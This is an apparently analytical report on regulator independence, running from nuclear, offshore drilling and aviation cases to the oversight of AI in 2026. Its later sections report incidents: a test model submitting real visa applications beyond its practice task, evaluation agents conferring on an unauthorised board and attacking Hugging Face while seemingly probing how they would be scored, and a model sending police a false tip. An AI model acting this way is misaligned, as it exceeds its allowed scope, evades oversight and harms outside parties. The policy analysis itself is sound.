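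In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model reactor core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the model. A real core was 144 inches long and differed in other ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC then issued interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

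The news came out anyway, and the AEC held public hearings. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes Daniel Ford, a campaigner from the Union of Concerned Scientists, who testified in August 1972 that he was astonished by how many people there disagreed with the AEC's official position. According to the NRC's history, scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the campaigners' doubts. The NRC has some reason to make its predecessor look bad, but its history also calls the campaigners' language alarmist.

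The AEC had tried milder forms of separation. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners still ran both regulation and development. The Senate Committee on Government Operations noted in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that the commissioners' development work had many times the money and staff of their regulatory work. The original bill would have moved development to another agency and renamed what was left of the AEC. The committee objected that the regulators would still depend on the developers or outside contractors for safety research, so it gave the new commission its own research office and expected most of the AEC's 54 safety-research staff to move there.

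*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the opening of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to January 1975 and reports that the agency survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). No American commercial reactor has melted down since. But the NRC also rewrote many of its rules after the accident, and the utilities set up their own inspection body, so the 1974 split of the AEC can't fully explain that record.

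### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected reactors but belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the two during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission double-checked the agency's work.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in its 2012 report. It found that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the agency had not made TEPCO act. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which served as a second reviewer, had decided in 1993 that its guidelines need not cover a long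 power failure, and it asked the operators to write the justification.

Japan then abolished both bodies. A 2012 law created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached it to the environment ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Reactors could restart only after the authority approved them under stricter standards, so delay now kept a plant closed. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

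The separation weakened in one respect in 2023, when parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from a law that the authority administers to one that the industry ministry administers. Four of the authority's five commissioners accepted the accompanying changes to its safety rules, and the fifth, a geologist, voted against them. The authority still inspects ageing reactors, but the ministry, which promotes nuclear power, now decides whether to extend their operating lives.

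### The Minerals Management Service, split and reunited

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A year earlier, the service had exempted the drilling plan from a detailed environmental review. This case therefore involved a lack of scrutiny more than the overriding of an adverse finding.

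*Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) points out that the Deepwater Horizon spill drew attention to management problems investigators had already identified at the service. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (The Regulatory Review, 2011). He divided it into an office that collected revenue, a bureau that managed leases and a bureau that enforced safety. Reviews by the department and a presidential commission supported keeping safety enforcement separate from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

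The last part of that arrangement ended in July 2026. Salazar's successor Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus again in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, but left the revenue office independent to avoid conflicts of interest. The department argued that the two bureaus had duplicated management and computer systems and spent too much effort coordinating with each other. It also said that reviews had traced the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to the companies' operations, and that the stronger safety rules adopted since would stay in force.

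The companies' mistakes may explain why the well blew out, but they don't explain why the regulator failed to catch them. The department also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, the kind of pressure that the split was meant to keep away from inspectors. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports objections from Democrats and environmentalists. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Huffman) says that some lawmakers have asked Congress's audit office to investigate, and that the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the staff cuts are responsible.

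### Carrigan's case against splitting

In the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan disputes the diagnosis behind reforms like Salazar's. Commentators had blamed regulators' competing missions for the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima. Carrigan uses statistics, formal theory and a case study of offshore drilling to argue that one agency with competing missions can sometimes be better than two separate agencies.

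One reason is that splitting an agency can weaken coordination. Carrigan's book opens with the dispute over whether the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, should also supervise banks. Defenders argued that regular contact with banks helped the Fed decide when to make emergency loans and gave it useful data for setting rates. Opponents pointed out that several large banks had failed under its supervision. Similar arguments have kept the US Forest Service whole. It balances conflicting uses of the same forests, and Government Executive's *Mission Fissures* (2010) gives the argument that, if it were divided, two agencies with authority over the same land could end up fighting. In offshore drilling, the staff who assess the seabed before a lease sale presumably learn things about the rock that would help well inspectors.

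Splitting an agency may also fail to fix the problem that prompted the split. The Minerals Management Service's revenue staff worked largely in Colorado, far from the inspectors in the Gulf, so it isn't obvious that collecting royalties made the inspections lax. *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the service was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. If so, its successors would face the same political pressure. Three Mile Island also fits Carrigan's argument, because the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power when the accident happened.

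Structure can still affect how regulators behave and perform, as Carrigan and Poole (2015) accept in *Structuring Regulators*. The case for splitting the AEC was stronger than the case for splitting the Minerals Management Service, because the record shows that the AEC took money from safety research to spend on a reactor it wanted to build. A reformer could look for similar decisions before breaking up an agency. If the agency's leaders are trading safety against another goal, giving each goal its own leaders may help. If the agency is short of inspectors, a split could make matters worse by forcing two agencies to hire from the same small pool.

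### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote. The agency still relied on the industry for much of its work. Federal law lets it delegate checks of new aircraft to private individuals and companies, partly because it has never had enough engineers to do them all. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it was choosing, paying and managing many of the people who checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

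Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a single faulty sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems and not told the agency. In one simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in these roles perceived possible undue pressure.

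FAA managers also sometimes overrode the agency's engineers. The committee found that managers had sided with Boeing in a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after that analysis.

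In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for delegating FAA work to manufacturers but didn't end the practice. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with them. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but it returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

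The reforms did not prevent another serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight over Oregon because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers. It also found that ineffective FAA enforcement and auditing had contributed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence of whether Boeing's delegates now check designs more honestly. But it shows that the FAA had trouble supervising Boeing even where the problem was a repeated failure to follow written procedures.

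Boeing's delegates had inside access similar to what an embedded evaluator would have at an AI developer. They knew about problems that the FAA didn't, but they depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. Inside access therefore makes a reviewer useful to the public only if the reviewer can report bad news without risking their career.

### An investigator that can only recommend

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and placed it inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, though the crew landed safely. The board recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and to the floor's venting. The FAA instead relied on an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to improve the door. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10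 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

Later that year Congress took the board out of the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The department's own rules and operations might have contributed to an accident, so its staff could not investigate impartially. But Congress did not give the board power to order the FAA to act. The Secretary of Transportation has to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The board does have power over some smaller decisions, since it hears appeals from pilots and others whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked.

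The NTSB reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. This figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, so the record is less impressive than it looks for an agency with so little power. The table uses the board's figures for 2025 to show how much difference the open recommendations make.

| Recipient | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Open at year's end, unacceptable response |
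|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transportation agencies | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The FAA's acceptance rate was 60% among recommendations closed that year, and another 60 recommendations were still open with a response the board considered unacceptable. The last column is a backlog built up over many years, so it can't be combined with the others into a single rate. Still, an agency can resist a recommendation for years without lowering the 82% figure.

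The figure covers companies and local governments as well as federal regulators, and the board itself decides which responses are acceptable. Across all recipients, it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%. The web page NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives very different counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate of 88%. Recommendations also vary in how demanding they are, and an investigator could achieve a very high acceptance rate by never recommending anything expensive. The board counts the pipeline regulator's bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems as a success, but the board had recommended only that the regulator issue a bulletin.

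More demanding advice can take longer to carry out. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The board found within weeks that a helicopter route passed too close to the path of landing aircraft, and it reports that the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on its urgent recommendations. Its final report, a year later, made 50 recommendations about wider problems. In May 2026 the FAA's administrator told senators that the agency was making progress on the nearly three dozen addressed to it, according to the trade publication AIN (2026).

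The FAA did not accept all of the NTSB's recommendations. The Air Current reports that the agency would do no more than evaluate some of them, and would give further updates by the end of May 2027. For instance, it is still considering whether the airport accepts too many arrivals per hour, which the NTSB had linked to congestion at the time of the crash. In July 2026 the NTSB complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps, although it praised Congress for acting on many of its recommendations.

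If the board could set the number of arrivals itself, it would have to weigh safety against delays and fares, and airlines would have more reason to lobby it. After the next collision, it might have to investigate its own decision. The AEC had the same conflict of interest when it judged the safety of reactors it was promoting. An investigator that can only make recommendations has fewer decisions of its own to defend, so it can more easily blame a regulator in public, as the board did after the Boeing panel blew out. But the regulator can decline its advice, as the FAA did with the DC-10.

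This trade-off is plausible, but the board's history doesn't prove it, because there is no comparable board with the power to give orders. Lacking that power doesn't fully protect the board's members. They serve five-year terms, but President Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

A legislature can make an investigator more influential without letting it give orders. It can require the regulator to respond publicly to the investigator's recommendations, as American law does, or it can delay a decision until the regulator responds. The NTSB also has a legal right to collect evidence. An AI evaluator that could only make recommendations, with no right to collect evidence or receive a reply, would be much weaker than the NTSB.

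### Disasters as a sample

These cases are famous because things went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often a particular structure fails. Suppose that, of 40 regulators of hazardous industries, 30 also promote the industry and 10 do not. If a tenth of each group eventually presides over a disaster, three disasters will occur under regulators that also promote the industry and one under a regulator that does not. Someone who studied only the disasters would find a conflicting mission in three of the four cases, even though it had no effect on the rate of disasters.

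Inquiries also work backwards from the accident. Investigators who know that a tsunami flooded the plant will pick out the memo that warned of one, but not the dozens of memos about dangers that never materialised. A regulator who had acted on every warning might have closed safe plants.

Years without a major accident after a reform are also hard to interpret. If a blowout as large as Deepwater Horizon happened on average once every 30 years, there would be a nearly 60% chance of going 16 years without one even if the 2010 reforms had achieved nothing. The department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers after the spill, so a real improvement might have nothing to do with the split.

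The case histories are better evidence of how overrides happen than of how often they cause harm. The AEC withheld test results from Congress, and Boeing's delegates kept problems from the FAA, though such conduct may be rare elsewhere. To estimate how often overrides cause harm, researchers would also need records of warnings that regulators rejected without harm resulting. The NTSB's public database comes close, because it lists declined recommendations whether or not another accident followed. A similar register of AI evaluators' warnings and developers' replies would have to begin before the first disaster to avoid a bias toward warnings that preceded harm.

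## Legislatures, executives and elections in the oversight of AI

The United States took a first step towards such a register in October 2026, after an AI model under test submitted visa applications to the government. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had told the model to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

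That month three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling such events. It covers AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaks its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Recording near-misses would reduce the bias that comes from studying only disasters. But reporting to the government is one of the voluntary practices, so a developer can omit it.

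The table shows what public bodies could do in December 2026 about a frontier developer's decision to train, test or release a model.

| Body | See the evidence? | Delay the decision? | Reverse it? | Who can undo the body's action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies that review models under the June order | With the developer's consent | Only by persuasion | No | The president |
| Commerce Department, through export controls | What companies tell it or it can demand | Yes | Yes, by cutting off users | The department, the president or a court |
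| Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | What developers report | Only by persuasion | No | The president |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct | What it can compel | Only over unlawful conduct | Only over unlawful conduct | A court or a later commission |
| Congress | What it can subpoena | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | The president, by veto, or a court |
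| California and New York | What state law makes developers report | No | No | Congress, by preemption, or a court |
| European Commission | What it can demand, including access to the model | Yes | Yes, within the EU | The EU's courts |
| British government | With the developer's consent | Only by persuasion | No | There is no order to undo |

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document committing each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The directors can make managers fix a problem, but they are part of the company, and the accord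 gives nobody outside it the power to act if the directors do nothing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the FTC can pursue a company whose public statements mislead consumers.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action, but the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is designing a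 system for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton is considering making such reports mandatory. Unlike a police officer, though, the Force has no legislation of its own to enforce, and the president can close it as easily as he created it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

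The Force also has to keep America ahead in AI, which gives it a pair of duties like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The Justice Department's own task force, announced in November, has a similar pair. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating AI investigations and lawsuits while advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they settle a case or bring charges. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It also gives a few senior officials a chance to slow a case they dislike, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

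### A secret review and an abrupt shutdown

The June order set up the government's main scheme for examining models before release. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days to examine a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

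The administration finished the testing framework by early August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

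WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that developers can do little to challenge a finding that their model falls under the scheme, because the order defines no standard for making that finding. The order also gives no one a new right to enforce it in court. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some models need a security review before release, but argues that officials could publish the thresholds and classify only the tests. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They stated how long an encryption key had to be before a company needed permission, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

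The same export rules gave the government a much stronger power than the June order, which authorised no licensing of AI models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed an approved export licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the restriction covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic responded by blocking access to both models for all users.

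According to Engadget, the department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the order rested on a misunderstanding. Two weeks later the department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that over the same period OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers".

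The executive can therefore reverse a release quickly. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was right to do so in June, because it published neither the warnings nor its own assessment. If the models were dangerous, 19 days and a promise may not have been enough. The government mistakenly took a product away from Anthropic's customers if the company was right. Either way, the people affected had no forum for disputing the decision before it took effect.

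De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate with the informal review because resisting would be worse for them. The June episode makes that plausible, as does the Defense Department's decision in March to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. A formally voluntary scheme can still be difficult to refuse when the agency asking for access belongs to a government that can hurt the company in other ways.

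FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The FTC does not approve models in advance, but it can sometimes make a company delete algorithms it has already built, as it did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained them on users' pictures without proper consent. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he helps write the president's policy towards the developers his agency is investigating.

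### Congress after the November election

Congress can also compel evidence, but mostly through the party that chairs its committees. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over an attack by its agents on the website Hugging Face. House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The Democrats were then in the minority, so a company could decline without breaking any law.

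Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November election, according to Lau and colleagues, and will take over both chambers in January 2027. The people who made the 48-hour request can then back their questions with subpoenas. But a subpoena normally demands testimony or existing documents, so a lasting duty to report future incidents would still need a law. Hawley will lose influence at the same time, because committee chairs control subpoenas and his party will no longer hold the chairs.

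Passing a law will be much harder. A bill's supporters generally need 60 senators to end a filibuster, in which opponents delay a vote by refusing to close debate, and the Democrats are four short. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 290 representatives, 31 more than they have, and 67 senators, 11 more than they have. The president, 60 senators and a majority of the House are all veto points in Tsebelis's sense, and while they disagree, American developers are allowed by default to release models.

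Those veto points also protect what the executive has already done. Congress can repeal an order by statute only if the president signs the repeal or two-thirds of both chambers vote for it. The election changed who can question the White House but not the powers it holds. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the result does not rescind the June order or any other executive action on AI.

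Spending is different, because agencies run out of money if Congress does nothing. Jones Walker lists items Congress could fund or restrict, including technical staff at the federal standards institute NIST, enforcement at the FTC and lawsuits against state AI laws. The president can veto a spending bill but cannot spend money Congress has refused. But this check is blunt. If Congress blocked a whole budget to stop one lawsuit, it would also stop the safety tests it wanted to protect.

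The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. The FTC had only two members in August 2026, when it announced that it would stop bringing cases over practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. A Democratic Senate can't reverse that policy, but it can influence who joins the commission and sets its future policy.

It is unclear how far voters intended any of this. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and someone who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may have no view on how a laboratory should test a model. The National Law Review also cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. That is better evidence that voters want regulation in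 general, but it does little to help legislators choose between bills.

### Who could order a correction

Most of the federal proposals require somebody to examine a model. They differ more in who could do something about a bad result.

| Proposal | Who could order a correction | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | The government, by refusing approval | Before deployment |
| Gottheimer bill | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer would generally have to follow | Before deployment, if the NSA meets its deadline |
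| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When an evaluator reports an imminent danger |
| Kill-switch bill | The Department of Homeland Security | In certain emergencies |
| CLAIM Act draft | A court, by holding the developer liable | After the harm |

Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person had done it. Developers that expect to pay for accidents would have a reason to prevent them, though the act would not let the public stop a release. Liability works badly for the largest accidents, since even a very rich company cannot compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

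The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has drawn more attention than any other bill since the summer. It addresses risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These duties would let outsiders see more, but an auditor's findings would not be binding. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to add more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

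Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that go further. They include enforceable safety standards written by NIST and independent audits before release. Having NIST write the standards and someone else test models against them is close to the separation of functions that Waldron defends. The Sanders–Casar bill would give the government the firmest control, so a president who opposes mandatory licensing is probably least likely to sign it.

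### State laws and the fight over preemption

Congress has passed little AI legislation, so state laws impose most of the binding duties on American frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

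New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Neither state can now block a model's release under these laws. Illinois and California have since passed laws on outside auditing.

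Developers and the White House have tried to displace state AI rules in several ways. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in response that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

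Lawsuits can add to the pressure to change a law even before a court rules. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The governor signed the replacement in May 2026, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they weren't the only reason for it, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

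The election mattered more to whether Congress would displace state law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years. The July bill would still stop states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November, about two weeks after the election, Trahan announced that her new version would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. The outgoing Congress can still add preemption to a bill that has to pass before January, although Jones Walker notes that a similar attempt failed in 2025.

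The election also changed who enforces the state laws. Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in five states, including Texas, where the attorney general enforces the state's AI law. The statutes have not changed, but a new attorney general can drop a pending case or bring one that the previous attorney general would have ignored.

### The European Commission and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers that no American agency holds specifically over AI models. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand a developer's documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation gives it serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a large-scale risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk.

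The act calls both this and a withdrawal under Article 93 a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, which might still cost less than holding back a successful model for a few months. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw the model is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

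The act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but is not required to, so a cautious or overworked AI Office could set an alert aside. Like the American NTSB, the panel cannot give orders, but its alerts go to an authority that can take a model off the market.

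These powers don't let the Commission make a developer withdraw a model from markets outside the EU. The act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so the Commission has a less certain basis for acting on something that happens in a laboratory before release.

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with developers' agreement. Some harms could be punished afterwards under other laws. A government update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the committee cannot make ministers introduce a bill.

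A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most laws it wants, so gridlock doesn't explain why Britain has no such law. Ministers who hope to attract AI companies may prefer to rely on the companies' cooperation instead of legislating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face knew about it first because the intruders were in its own systems, and it disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

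METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. METR cannot compel evidence, so it depended on the access OpenAI agreed to give.

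Up to that point, the public account had come from the victim, the developer and an invited evaluator. OpenAI also took the most important corrective step itself, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Hawley opened his investigation in September, about two months after the attack. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the attack gave the agency more to look into but did not prompt the inquiry. Hawley and the FTC can both seek internal records that OpenAI had no reason to publish, such as messages that might show whether staff had seen warning signs before 11 July.

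Probably no American law required OpenAI to report the attack to a government. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents conferring on a secret board might meet that description, but OpenAI could respond that the agents had misused a badly secured test without deceiving anybody. October's federal definition of a control incident would easily cover the attack, but it is voluntary and came three months too late.

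The powers over releases did not help either. The June order and most of the federal bills concern models close to release, but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's visa applications both happened during testing. A regulator that first sees a model 30 days before release may miss the dangerous period. California's requirement for summaries of risk from internal use is one of the few legal duties that apply at this earlier stage, and developers write the summaries themselves.

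### A false tip in Philadelphia

Governments have mostly responded to such incidents by asking for faster reports. Their deadlines differ.

| Source of the deadline | Time allowed | When the time starts | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When the developer discovers the incident | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | Law from January 2027 |
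| House Democrats | 48 hours | When the developer detects the incident | Request |
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediate | Unspecified | Warning |

The shorter deadlines might achieve little, as another of Anthropic's incidents shows. In July 2026 one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

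Nearly all of that delay came before detection. If the 48-hour rule had been law, Anthropic would have had to tell Congress in late September, only days before it told the police. The officers who received the tip in July would still not have known all summer that a machine had written it. A deadline that starts at detection also gives a developer a reason not to look very hard, because it doesn't have to report what it hasn't noticed.

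Better monitoring would have saved more time. The federal practices recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, test whether their monitors work and keep evidence. A legislature could make these steps mandatory, and could also require developers who find a fault to search old test logs for other instances of it. The regulator could then ask why a developer took ten weeks to notice a problem, as well as whether it reported the problem promptly once it had.

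Stricter duties might make incident reports less frank. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will want to keep it vague. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage openness, but people harmed by a model would have to prove their case without the best account of what went wrong.

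### Too few experts or too many overseers

Critics of legislative oversight doubt that elected bodies can use the powers they have. In 1995, Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third. Congress's audit office has since built up a science and technology team, but few people in Congress could judge for themselves whether a developer's filters would stop an attack on a water utility. The experts who could are likely to work for developers or rely on them for access.

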